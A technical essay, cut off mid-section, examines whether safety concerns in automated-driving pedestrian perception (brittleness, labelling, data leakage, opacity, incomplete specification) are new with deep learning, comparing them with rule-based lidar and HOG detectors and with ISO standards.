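# Which Safety Concerns in Automated-Driving Perception Are Specific to Deep Learning

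## Perception before and after deep learning, and what "specific" means

An automated vehicle needs a continuously updated description of its surroundings that includes where the lane goes, which objects are nearby, what each of them is and how fast it is moving. The vehicle's perception component is the software that builds this description from camera images, radar echoes or laser measurements. Planning software then uses the description to choose a path and a speed, so it cannot brake for a pedestrian who is missing from the description.

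In the foreword to Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben's *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (2022), Mohan Trivedi, a longtime intelligent-vehicle researcher at the University of California, San Diego, dates the field's latest phase from 2015. This phase is marked by the use of deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers that learn both their features and their decisions from data. Trivedi calls the earlier detectors, which used hand-designed features, "brittle", and recalls that the new methods seemed to offer a solution. But *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes brittleness as a source of weakness in deep networks themselves.

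Either the word refers to two different weaknesses or the remedy did not work. The same doubt applies to many of the concerns on the lists that engineers at Bosch and elsewhere have published about the safety of deep networks. Some of those concerns are surely new, but others may be as old as attempts to detect people in images. The distinction matters in practice because an old problem may already have remedies.

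### What goes in and what comes out

A perception component takes in sensor data and outputs a set of objects, each with a class and a position. Abrecht and colleagues analyze only networks that locate each object or classify each pixel, because a single label for the whole image, such as "contains a pedestrian", would be useless for driving.

No one can check such a component by trying every input. A single greyscale window of 64 by 128 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, can take 256^8192 different values, a number with almost twenty thousand digits. This difficulty comes from the camera and the task, so it applies equally to hand-written software that reads the same window, though it is sometimes presented as a difficulty with neural networks.

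### Three ways to find a pedestrian

In rule-based perception, engineers write the thresholds, geometry and filters, and no part of the system is trained on labelled examples. *Moving Object Detection with Laser Scanners* (Mertz, Navarro-Serment and colleagues, 2013) describes such a system from Carnegie Mellon University, which ran on transit buses and military robots. It uses a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser beam, one direction after another. In the version for three-dimensional scanners, the software first removes the ground by keeping only points within a band of heights, usually from 0.5 to 3 metres. It then groups the remaining points into clusters, adding a point to a cluster if the distance between them is below a threshold. Each cluster becomes a candidate object, which is tracked from scan to scan by a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position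 and velocity from noisy measurements.

To decide whether a candidate is a person, the software scores four things: its size, the distance it has travelled, and how much its size and its velocity vary. The scores combine as

strength of detection = size × distance × √(size variation × velocity variation)

and anything above a final threshold counts as human. Buildings and vehicles fail on size. Posts and barrels fail on distance travelled. Bushes fail on the variation scores, because their outline changes a good deal between scans.

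On moving people, this classifier reached 75% precision (three in four of its detections were real people) at 80% recall (it recognised four in five of the people in the test). It had difficulty with people standing still because its formula multiplies the scores together. Someone who has not moved gets a low distance score, as a post does, and a good size score does little to make up for that. Other failures came from the sensor or the surroundings. A splash of water lasting a fifth of a second was registered as an object, and a person walking beside tall grass was split into new tracks 57 times in one run.

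Rule-writers use data too, but by hand and in small amounts. To develop a warning that someone had fallen under the bus, the Carnegie Mellon engineers staged falls, used them to adjust the rules and parameters, and then reported that all 12 staged events gave correct warnings. This test has the same weakness as testing a machine learning model on its training data, because the test cases had already shaped the system.

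In classical learned perception, engineers still design the features, the numbers that summarise an image, but an algorithm learns from labelled examples how to weigh them. The best-known example is the pedestrian detector in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005). Its features, called HOG for short, record which way the edges run in each part of an image.

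The software divides a window of 64 by 128 pixels into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels that overlap by half, with 7 across and 15 down, or 105 in total. Each block contains four cells of 8 by 8 pixels. Within each cell, the software sorts the brightness gradients into 9 bins by direction, giving strong edges more weight than weak ones. This gives a list of 105 × 4 × 9 = 3,780 numbers for the window.

A linear support vector machine then turns the list into a decision. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and reports a person if the sum is high enough. Training sets the weights by looking for the boundary that separates windows labelled as person from windows labelled as background with the widest margin. To search a whole image, the detector classifies windows at many positions and sizes. The designers build their own knowledge into the features. For example,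 they designed a local contrast normalisation step by hand to handle changes in lighting, and *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* reports that doing this well was important for accuracy. The weights capture what people look like, and the quality of the labelled pictures limits how well they do so.

A deep network also learns its features during training. Faster R-CNN, a general object detector that *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) applied to pedestrian detection, passes the image through a stack of filters. Early layers respond to edges and colours and later ones to larger patterns, but no engineer chooses these features. A first stage then proposes boxes that may hold an object, and a second stage classifies each box and corrects its position. During training, every error on a labelled image leads to small changes in weights throughout the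 stack. The HOG detector has 3,780 weights and a constant, while VGG16, which several pedestrian detectors of the mid-2010s used, has about 138 million weights in its original form.

The boundaries between these designs are blurred. A deep detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one person, and a hand-written rule called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes its close neighbours. *WiderPerson* (2019), which introduced a dataset of dense crowds, points out that this step usually involves no training yet greatly influences performance. When two people stand close together, the rule can delete the box for one of them. The cause of that failure is a threshold of the kind Carnegie Mellon's engineers would have written, even though it occurs inside a deep learning detector.

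### How a perception error becomes a hazard

The standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022, since marked for revision), covers systems that can be dangerous even when nothing in them is broken. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a limit of a function that works as built but can still contribute to a hazard. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip or a software bug.

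ISO (2022) distinguishes two types of insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the written requirements. For example, if they omit an uncommon road sign, the system cannot process it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range. Either can have no effect for years, until a triggering condition, a circumstance on the road, turns it into a wrong output, which the standard calls an output insufficiency. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives missed objects and ghost objects as examples. The wrong output may then contribute to hazardous vehicle behaviour, and whether this harms anyone depends on what else is on the road.

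This chain does not require machine learning. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) illustrates it with a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The limit has no visible effect on a straight road, but on a curve the radar detects a slower car ahead late. ISO's introduction lists poor perception of the environment and poor robustness to varying sensor input as possible causes of hazards. It describes such factors as relevant "in particular" to machine learning, which does not exclude other methods.

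The Bosch engineers add a safety concern to the start of the causal chain, which they define as the underlying source of a functional insufficiency. In one of their examples, a network was never trained on a certain kind of stop sign (the concern), the car meets such a sign (the triggering condition), the network fails to recognise it (the output insufficiency), and the car does not stop. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different one that also requires stopping, it still makes an error, but a harmless one.

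Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) argue in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that missing an obstacle in one frame may be harmless, since the car can brake harder a moment later, but missing it in many consecutive frames can lead to a collision. A detector's error rate on separate images, which most of the research measures, is therefore not enough to measure danger.

The SOTIF standard excludes cybersecurity threats, yet Abrecht and colleagues use a sticker designed to fool the network as an example of a triggering condition. Deliberate attacks are therefore a borderline case for SOTIF, and it is better to identify them as such than to group them with conditions like bad weather.

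### Four questions and four verdicts

The Bosch engineers sort their concerns into four categories. They call two of them, data preparation and network characteristics, specific to deep learning, and treat the other two as concerns for any driving component. But their contrast is between deep networks and everything else, and "everything else" includes the HOG detector, which cannot work without a training set either. A claim that something is specific needs a named alternative. Four questions supply it for each concern:

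1. Did the problem occur in rule-based or classical learned perception?
2. Is it larger or smaller in deep networks on the same task?
3. Is the mechanism the same?
4. Do the old remedies still work?

A problem is specific to deep learning if it appears in deep networks but not in classical learned perception or hand-written rules. If it also appears in classical learned perception, but not in the same form in hand-written rules, it is specific to learning from data rather than to depth. Some problems are common to all perception in an open world, and affect all three designs because unforeseen situations keep arising on the road. A problem is different in degree if older perception had it too but measurements show it to be larger or smaller in deep networks. This last category can overlap with the others. For example, a weakness may affect all learned perception and still be much worse in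 one kind.

Asking about mechanism and remedies helps avoid treating problems as the same just because they share a name. Clothing is a good test case. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, ran three 2023 cars at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit track (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all. The Subaru hit the dummy in only one run of the whole study. More light did not always help. With the dummy in white, the Honda cut its speed by 95% under the weaker street lighting and by 62% under the stronger.

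An earlier system failed in a similar way. Mertz and colleagues report that a bus's scanner did not detect a person in dark clothes on a rainy day. The cause was probably physical. Either wet cloth reflected the laser away from the sensor or dark cloth absorbed it, and software could not recover the missing point. The institute does not know why the Honda and the Mazda failed, and its article does not say what kind of perception software they used. We can't tell which problem is larger because nobody put the bus and the cars through the same test. Combining sensors seems to be a remedy for both. The Carnegie Mellon engineers combined different types partly to get better detection than one type could give, and the Bosch engineers also recommend combining sensors. We can conclude that clothing can defeat very different kinds of perception, but neither case supports a claim about deep learning.

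### Harder tasks for better detectors

Comparing the size of a problem across eras is difficult because researchers build a harder test once detectors do well on the current one. They did this before deep learning too. HOG features separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing MIT pedestrian database, so Dalal and Triggs published a harder set of more than 1,800 images along with the method.

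The Caltech benchmark, video from a car driving around Los Angeles, later became a standard test. Its usual score is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians a detector fails to find, averaged over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. The "reasonable" version of the test counts only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020), a survey, credits deep methods with a significant drop in miss rates on this benchmark. CompACT-Deep, one of the detectors behind that drop, had a miss rate of 11.7% on the reasonable set. The survey classes it as a hybrid of older and deep features. The detector in *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018) reached 6.45%, or 4.36% with the corrected labels from *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016).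 Correcting the labels changed the result so much that the benchmark has little left to measure, and the survey judged it close to saturated.

Under heavy occlusion, however, CompACT-Deep missed 65.8%. The near-perfect result of 2005 came from an easy database, while this one came from people who were mostly hidden, so the difference does not mean that perception had become worse.

Researchers and organisations that test finished cars have increasingly focused on harder cases. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, proposes checking pedestrian detection separately at night, behind vehicles, at a distance, in motion blur, in glare and in dense crowds. IIHS ratings now emphasise performance in the dark. AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, an article on tests by the American motoring organisation of that name, reports that cars avoided a pedestrian at night in none of the tests in 2019 and in 60%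 of them in 2025. The remaining 40% failure rate is therefore an improvement, although it would look like a new defect in a list of failures.

The job of perception changes along with the test. The bus system only warned a driver. The Carnegie Mellon engineers reviewed five hours of driving and found that 43 of its 67 most urgent warnings were false. Drivers still considered the system acceptable but wanted fewer false warnings. An automated vehicle that braked hard for each of those 43 would soon be taken off the road. Better perception also encourages companies to widen the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, and every new city or season brings triggering conditions that the older systems never encountered.

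Older figures can also make a system look better than it was because of what they leave out. The lidar classifier's 80% recall covers only objects that the tracker had already detected. It excludes a person in wet, dark clothes who returned no laser points, whereas the Caltech test would count that person as a miss. The absence of a problem from the older literature is also weak evidence that older systems didn't have it. Nobody in 2005 was planning to let a HOG detector drive a car through a city unsupervised, so many of the tests on which deep networks now do badly had no earlier counterpart.

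The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that test older and newer detectors on the same images with the same scoring. Without such an experiment, the mechanism and the record of old remedies can still show whether a problem is new, but not whether it has grown.

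## The Bosch concern lists of 2020 and 2024

Engineers at Bosch, the German car-parts manufacturer, have published two lists of safety concerns about deep networks in perception. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) listed nine. Two of its four authors then worked with two other Bosch engineers on a revised list of fourteen (Abrecht and colleagues), which first appeared in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2024. Both lists came from analysis and discussion among specialists. Neither group tested an older detector against a new one, so their claims about what is specific to deep learning rest on argument rather than measurement.

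### Nine concerns and a footnote

Willers and colleagues count something as a safety concern if it directly causes a functional insufficiency, or if it makes the system so opaque that engineers struggle to assess its safety. Their nine concerns are:

1. The development data do not approximate the real world well. Some conditions may be over-represented, or the camera may sit at a slightly different angle from one car to the next.
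2. The world changes after training, for instance when manufacturers release vehicles with a new look.
3. Engineers cannot explain how the network arrives at its outputs.
4. Nobody knows how the network will behave in rare critical situations, because meeting them all by chance would take an impossible number of driving hours.
5. The network's stated confidence is unreliable.
6. The network is brittle. Noise, weather, rotation or deliberate manipulation can change its output.
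7. The test data are too similar to the training data, as when neighbouring video frames end up in both.
8. Poor labels spoil both the training and the test results.
9. The usual metrics ignore safety. For a car travelling at 30 km/h, they count a missed pedestrian 500 metres away the same as one directly in front.

The authors compare deep networks with rule-based functions twice, with opposite results. In the introduction, rule-based functions do worse because engineers cannot specify every appearance of a pedestrian well enough for an algorithm to recognise all of them. Under the third concern, deep networks do worse because engineers can hardly ever trace their output back to a cause in the input. This hampers standard safety methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the events that could produce it.

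Neither comparison involves classical learned perception. Willers and colleagues touch on it only in a footnote, where they grant that many of the concerns may also hold for other kinds of machine learning but don't say which ones.

They explain that a supervised algorithm has to infer the relation between inputs and labels from a limited dataset, and that it goes wrong wherever its approximation is poor. This cause seems not to be specific to deep learning. They cite an introduction to statistical learning theory from a 2003 summer school, well before deep networks became dominant in pedestrian detection, and a HOG detector depends on its sample of labelled windows in the same way.

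By contrast, the Bosch lists attribute the opacity concerns to properties specific to deep learning. A network divides its input space into irregular regions that have no meaning for a person. The linear support vector machine in a HOG detector divides its feature space with a single flat boundary, so deep learning does differ from classical learned perception here, although people can't visualize a flat boundary in 3,780 dimensions either.

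The proposed remedies divide in much the same way. Willers and colleagues recommend guidelines for splitting the data to avoid overlap between training and test sets, such as collecting test images on different days and in different places. They also recommend labelling guidelines and checks to guard against poor labels. A team building a HOG detector could adopt both remedies unchanged. However, one of the proposed defences against manipulated images calculates bounds on the activity of a particular type of unit inside the network, and a HOG detector has no such units.

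One of their arguments that these concerns are new is weak. They write that deep learning brings safety problems that ISO 26262, the standard for faults, does not cover, most notably that a network may fail to detect an object. But the cruise-control radar with the narrow field of view had the same problem, and it used no learning.

### Fourteen concerns in four categories

The 2024 revision kept six of the nine concerns largely unchanged, extended three and added two. The biggest change was to split the first concern, about unrepresentative data, into four.

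| Category | Concern in 2024 | What can go wrong | Number in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the operational design domain | Engineers can describe the driving conditions only coarsely | 1 |
| Open-world context | Insufficient coverage of the open-world domain | The collected data miss rare or unforeseen parts of it | 1 |
| Open-world context | Distributional shift over time | Seasons, ageing sensors, fashions and new technology change the input | 2 |
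| Data and dataset preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | Test data are not independent of development, so results look too good | 7 |
| Data and dataset preparation | Insufficient labelling quality | Wrong labels cause systematic errors and unreliable tests | 8 |
| Data and dataset preparation | Susceptibility to data biases | Imbalances in the data give the network unwanted properties | 1 |
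| Data and dataset preparation | Domain mismatch | Development data come from other cameras, processing or regions than the car will meet | 1 |
| Network characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model-building process | Design choices have side effects that tests may not reveal | New |
| Network characteristics | Uncertainty quantification challenges | The network misjudges how far its output can be trusted | 5 |
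| Network characteristics | Brittleness | Harmless changes in the input cause large changes in the output | 6 |
| Network characteristics | Incomprehensibility | Engineers cannot follow how the network reaches a prediction | 3 |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | The trained network differs from what its developers wanted or wrote down | New |
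| Analysis and evaluation | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Average scores hide the errors that matter for driving | 9 |
| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Tests contain too few unusual cases | 4 |

Abrecht and colleagues call two of their four categories, data and network, specific to deep learning. The first concern of 2020 has four successors. Two are in these categories and supposedly apply only to deep networks, while the other two now apply to every component.

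Abrecht and colleagues sort concerns by their source to help companies assign each one to the right team, since automated driving involves system engineers, data engineers, machine learning engineers, safety engineers and people who verify and validate the result. For example, they put changes in the world over time under open-world context and a change of camera under data preparation. They say that one method, drift detection, may help with both, but they separate the two because a company cannot control how the world changes. That is a sensible reason to give the problems to different people, but it does not show that older detectors work as well after a change of camera.

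### Testing the division on its own wording

The definitions allow a simple check: replace "deep network" with "HOG detector" and see whether the sentence is still true.

Leakage between training and test data is not specific to deep learning. Abrecht and colleagues assume that training and test data are independent samples, an assumption every method that learns from examples needs. One precaution they mention comes from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes whose creators kept each city's images in a single split. This would protect a HOG detector equally well. Hand-written rules can have a similar problem, as the Carnegie Mellon bus warning did with its staged falls.

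The definition of the labelling concern refers to supervised learning in general, which includes support vector machines. Bad labels can also mislead someone testing hand-written rules, but they can't make the rules themselves worse unless an engineer adjusts the rules to fit the labels.

The example of data bias is that wheelchair users appear less often in the data than walking pedestrians because there are fewer of them in the world. Abrecht and colleagues explain that a network's properties emerge from training and nobody specifies them. The weights of a HOG detector also emerge from training, but engineers choose the features those weights apply to.

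This difference matters most for domain mismatch. The stated concern is that the model may not learn the right features if the training images come from the wrong camera or region. HOG features are fixed, so that part of the concern doesn't apply to them. The weights could still be fitted to the wrong camera, and a test on the wrong images would give a misleading score. Based on wording alone, all four data concerns are specific to learning from data, but none is specific to deep learning.

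The network category is more mixed. Its new entry, on model building, covers the choice of training data, architecture and loss function (the formula that scores errors during training). Cross-entropy, a common loss function, does not reflect that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Training a network to resist deliberate attacks may also make it worse on ordinary images. Support vector machines also need a loss function and a selection of training data. A deep network probably involves more such choices, and more ways to get them wrong, but that would be a difference in degree.

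Abrecht and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty with uncertainty to the driving domain and most of it to deep networks. One of their complaints is about softmax, a final step that converts a network's scores into numbers that add up to one across a fixed list of classes. An object that belongs to none of the classes still receives a score for each, which makes softmax a poor fit for an open world. But this problem comes from the fixed list, and a HOG detector also has one, containing only "person" and "background".

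Their definition of brittleness requires only that a change that preserves a scene's meaning can greatly change the prediction. It doesn't mention layers or learning. In their example, a detector reports a person after a guitar is pasted over a picture of a monkey. They also count as brittle a detector that finds an object in one video frame and loses it in the next. The Carnegie Mellon lidar software had a similar weakness when someone walked beside tall grass. It takes experiments to determine whether deep networks are more brittle than older detectors, or brittle in a new way.

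Incomprehensibility is the only concern whose definition explicitly contrasts deep networks with classical learned perception. Abrecht and colleagues attribute it to the replacement of "well-understood hand-crafted feature extractors" by learned features, and to the large numbers of neurons with non-linear functions that obscure the link between features and output. Neither cause applies to a HOG detector with a linear classifier, because its features are hand-crafted and its output is a linear function of them.

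The difficulty of understanding a network also fits awkwardly on the list. The 2024 paper defines a safety concern as a source of functional insufficiency. Failing to understand a network makes it harder to find out why the network missed a pedestrian, and harder to write a convincing safety argument, but it doesn't cause the miss. The broader 2020 definition covered this kind of concern.

Conversely, the categories supposedly common to all components contain claims specific to deep networks. Under misalignment, Abrecht and colleagues write that engineers implement a rule-based algorithm explicitly, while a network acquires its function implicitly through training. Two networks can therefore achieve the same score and still have completely different weaknesses. Abrecht and colleagues admit that intention and specification arguably belong to general systems engineering, but say they included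 the concern because deep learning makes it particularly challenging.

### Three meanings of "specific"

Some of this confusion comes from the word "specific". A concern might be specific to deep learning because it occurs only there, because it is most pressing there, or because it calls for an engineering process that other software does not need.

Incomprehensibility is the only concern whose definition supports the claim that it is unique to deep networks, and even that claim depends on how well engineers understood the older detectors. Showing that a concern is most pressing in deep networks would require measuring it in the older detectors too. For example, the Bosch engineers cite evidence that deep networks are often overconfident, but they give no figure for a support vector machine for comparison.

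The claim about process is the most convincing. People who write rules by hand don't need labelling guidelines for training images, a policy on which cities go into which data split, or someone to justify a loss function. A company that had only written rules by hand would have to set all of this up, and someone assigning work there could reasonably call it specific to deep learning. But some of it would already have been in place at a company that trained HOG detectors.

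Abrecht and colleagues don't say which meaning they intend, but their emphasis on teams best fits the claim about process. Read this way, their division is useful and mostly right, but it is misleading to cite it as evidence that older detectors did not have these problems.

### Rival explanations

There is also disagreement about where the problems come from, which matters because the explanations imply different remedies.

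Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, come close to the view that deep networks have weaknesses of a new kind. They adopt a definition under which such a weakness is "inherent to the technology" of deep networks, and discuss five: poor generalisation, heavy demands on computing hardware, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. They attribute some causes to nurture, such as biased data or poor labels, which developers can often fix, and others to nature, meaning the architecture itself, which are harder to remove.

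But a weakness inherent in deep networks can also be inherent in other methods. The paper gives a pedestrian floating in mid-air as an example of an implausible output. A HOG detector scores each window separately, so nothing in it rules out a floating pedestrian either. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that tiny deliberate changes can fool a network because linear decision boundaries are fragile in high-dimensional spaces. The classifier in a HOG detector also has such a boundary, so if their explanation is correct, the weakness is older than deep networks.

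A second view is that deep learning mainly made old problems larger and harder to see. Parts of ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report for all industries, support this view. Engineers have traditionally considered decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests, fairly easy to inspect. The report warns that in real applications even these quickly become too complex to understand, which would mean that opacity comes from a model's size as much as from its depth.

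On deliberate attacks, however, ISO/IEC side with those who see something new. They write that complex AI models can have "specific weaknesses not found in other types of systems". The statement compares AI with other systems, with neural networks as the main example, so it does not show whether a simpler trained classifier has the same weaknesses.

A third view attributes the problem to the open world. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) are its best-known advocates, though *Mind the Gaps* treats the open world as one of three causes of a "semantic gap" between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. The three causes are an environment too complex and changeable to describe in full, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. They note that making a specification match its designers' intentions was already a general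 problem in complex systems.

The second case study, of a program that advises doctors on treating sepsis, suggests that the gap does not depend on roads or cameras. The program sorts patients into 750 states using 48 variables, a tiny input compared with a camera image, but its designers still could not fully specify what good treatment was.

Burton and colleagues hold machine learning partly responsible. Developers can train a network to recognize pedestrians without a written description, but they still have to show that what it learned matches what they wanted, so machine learning only appears to solve the specification problem. They illustrate this with an imagined network that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one frame, then 26% for a human and 67% for a road sign in the next, almost identical frame. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, also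 attribute the problem to both the open environment and AI.

The Bosch engineers accept part of this view. Abrecht and colleagues write that the remaining risk from unknown influences affects every automated driving system, whether or not it uses deep networks.

These explanations lead to different predictions about replacing a deep network with an older detector while keeping the images the same. A problem that is new in kind should disappear, one of scale and opacity should shrink or become easier to diagnose, and one caused by the open world should remain. The correct explanation may differ among the fourteen concerns.

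### Where the standards draw the line

The standards bodies ISO and IEC sort AI technology into three classes by whether adequate safety methods exist for it, not by network depth. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up for the shortfall. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when their report came out. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries that run them can be Class I.

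Membership in Class I depends on whether people can check the model's parameters. Values that an engineer sets by hand qualify because they reflect knowledge that colleagues can review. Learned values can also qualify if engineers are able to analyse and verify them afterwards. By this test, the thresholds in the Carnegie Mellon lidar software would be Class I, but a large network would not. A HOG detector might or might not qualify, depending on whether anyone can interpret its weights.

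Using a deep network does not automatically put a system in the worst class, either. In one of the report's examples, a network on an industrial robot estimates distances from camera images so that the robot can stop before it hits someone. ISO/IEC put it in Class II on the grounds that engineers can find suitable methods for each safety property it needs.

Other difficulties in the same report apply to machine learning in general. The chosen training data replaces a written specification, so no one can trace a behaviour back to a requirement. Safety engineers also like to test each protective measure separately, but training images added to address one risk may change how the model handles another. Retraining a support vector machine can have the same effect, because all its weights come from the same optimisation.

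ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts and extends the existing standards on faults and on SOTIF. It focuses mainly on machine learning, but it is not limited to particular AI methods, and ISO chose not to go into the details of deep networks. A HOG detector in a new production car would therefore fall within its scope. ISO considers the older standard on faults sufficient for some AI technology, which corresponds to Class I. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

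Pavlitska and colleagues argue that existing standards do not fully cover the limitations of deep networks. They propose analysing accidental hazards and deliberate attacks together, and try this on their five limitations, using risk ratings that they acknowledge are their own judgement. For poor generalisation, they identify the hazard that the car fails to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions and hits it. The same entry would have suited the bus scanner that failed on dark clothes in the rain.

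## Incomplete specification: the 2012 analysis of driver assistance

The first concern on Bosch's revised list is that engineers can describe the operational design domain only coarsely. They can describe an intersection by its lanes, lights and traffic, and add weather, colours and textures. But Abrecht and colleagues note that the combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite, so a complete written description is impossible.

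An older analysis supports their view that this difficulty is not confined to deep networks. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* appeared in 2012, before deep networks were common in cars. In it, Spanfelner, Richter and four colleagues examined whether driver assistance could satisfy ISO 26262, the standard on faults that ISO had published in November 2011. All six worked for Bosch or TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. They concluded that systems which interpret traffic and predict what it will do have fundamental weaknesses that no progress in sensors or computing power would remove.

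### From a safety goal to a requirement

Under ISO 26262, engineers refine safety goals step by step into system requirements, software requirements and code. They then test the result at each level against the matching description. The facts and assumptions about the world that justify each refinement form what Spanfelner and colleagues call a deductive model.

The first example is an emergency brake. The safety goal is to prevent unintended activation, but engineers cannot test software against the word "unintended". They might therefore write that the brake must not activate if the system detects no obstacle. This is testable, but it assumes that braking is unintended whenever there is no obstacle. The real aim is to protect road users, so even the original goal assumes that needless braking endangers someone, which is not always true.

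For anti-lock brakes and stability control, the deductive model is the physics of the vehicle. Spanfelner and colleagues consider it complete enough to show that the design is free of unsafe behaviour. A system that reacts to other road users also needs less certain assumptions, such as how quickly drivers react or how well their tyres grip. Without these assumptions, an emergency braking system could predict a collision with certainty only a few hundred milliseconds ahead, too late to be of much use.

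A deductive model can be inadequate in two main ways. It can be oversimplified, leaving out a distinction that matters for safety, or underspecified, covering only a sample of cases, so that engineers have to generalise from the sample to the rest.

### The airbag and the pothole

Spanfelner and colleagues use an airbag to illustrate oversimplification. An airbag should open in an accident and stay closed otherwise. Its software cannot sense an accident directly, so designers treat acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction as an accident. In the example, a pothole produced the same acceleration and set off the airbag. The software had met its specification, and even a perfect implementation could not have distinguished the pothole from an accident because both gave it the same input.

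The example comes from a German court case about a BMW. *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), the judgment of the country's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, gives more detail. In April 2003 two side airbags went off next to the driver, who blamed a pothole or a swerve onto the unpaved shoulder. A lower court found that the system had behaved as designed. Hard blows to the underside of the car had caused vibrations very similar to those of a crash. Spanfelner and colleagues write that the airbag led to an accident, but the driver claimed that the airbags themselves had injured an artery in the neck and that a stroke followed.

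Oversimplification is common and often harmless. For example, only a small range of accelerations could come from either a crash or a trivial event, and designers set their threshold within that range. They can also look for problems before anyone writes code by asking what else could cause such an acceleration.

The Carnegie Mellon lidar software also contains an oversimplified model of a person, because its formula relies on movement.

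### When only samples exist

Nobody can write down a definition of "pedestrian" or "vehicle" that covers everything a camera might see. Engineers instead collect and label examples, choose a general type of function, and adjust its parameters until it does well on those examples. Nothing specifies the right answer for any other input. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that even thousands of hours of labelled driving would cover only a very small part of all possible situations.

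The choice of function can also be wrong from the start. The 2012 analysis illustrates this with points taken from a sine curve. Over a short stretch, the points lie close to a straight line, so a linear function can fit them well. Further along, the curve bends away, and no slope or intercept can make the line follow it.

Spanfelner and colleagues find the same gap whether the parameters are set by machine learning or by hand, which is their most important point for the question of what is new. They attribute the difficulty to the recognition task, because only samples of the right answers exist.

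The longest example in the 2012 analysis, an emergency brake that relies on radar alone, does not depend on machine learning. The system represents a vehicle by a pattern of radar reflections. Vehicles can produce endless patterns, so engineers have to define the link between pattern and vehicle from a sample, which makes the model underspecified. The model is also oversimplified, because different objects can produce the same reflections. The radar in the example cannot measure height, so a drinks can or a gully cover might look like a car and trigger the brake, which risks a collision from behind. A different sensor might solve the problem of the can, but other problems would remain. For instance, manufacturers build dummy cars that look real to a sensor, although hitting one does no damage.

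Rule-based perception therefore suffered from incomplete specification before deep learning. A HOG detector also has this problem, because its only specification of a person is a set of labelled image windows.

### What tests can still prove

For the airbag, engineers could write a precise software requirement, such as firing above a given acceleration, and check the code against it. For object recognition, the software requirements describe only a general-purpose tool, such as a network with a training algorithm or a formula with adjustable thresholds, and do not define a pedestrian. The behaviour that matters for safety appears only after someone has tuned the parameters, so the earlier tests cannot check it. The chain from safety goal to code therefore has a gap, and the sample data are only a partial specification.

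Ordinary software tests remain useful for finding programming errors, but Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that underspecified models make classic verification "largely ineffective with respect to safety goals". In their neural network example, code coverage rules require engineers to test each untrained neuron. The authors agree that someone must show that "neurons behave like neurons", but such tests don't show whether the trained network will recognise an obstacle. Similarly, testing a hand-tuned formula can show that the software calculates it correctly but not that its parameters are right.

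Their solution was to accept that some risk will remain and to measure it. They describe two ways of doing this for the radar brake:

- Engineers can examine the assumption. They estimate how often a can will lie at the angle, distance and relative speed that would trigger the brake, and separately check that the code is correct.
- They can run the finished system on a large enough set of real data and count its errors.

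Either way, they must test each stage on the actual output of the stage before it, including its measurement errors, because a classifier in a car never receives ideal data. A third option is to let the brake react only to moving objects. This would prevent braking for the cans, but the brake would also not react to a stationary car.

Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to cover such weaknesses. ISO later dealt with them in the separate SOTIF standard.

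### A second meaning of "underspecified"

Machine learning researchers now often use the word in a different sense. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data. Those models may behave differently in use.

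Their clearest vision result comes from ResNet-50, a deep network that classifies photographs. They trained it 50 times on the same images, changing only the random seed, a number that controls arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the networks' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

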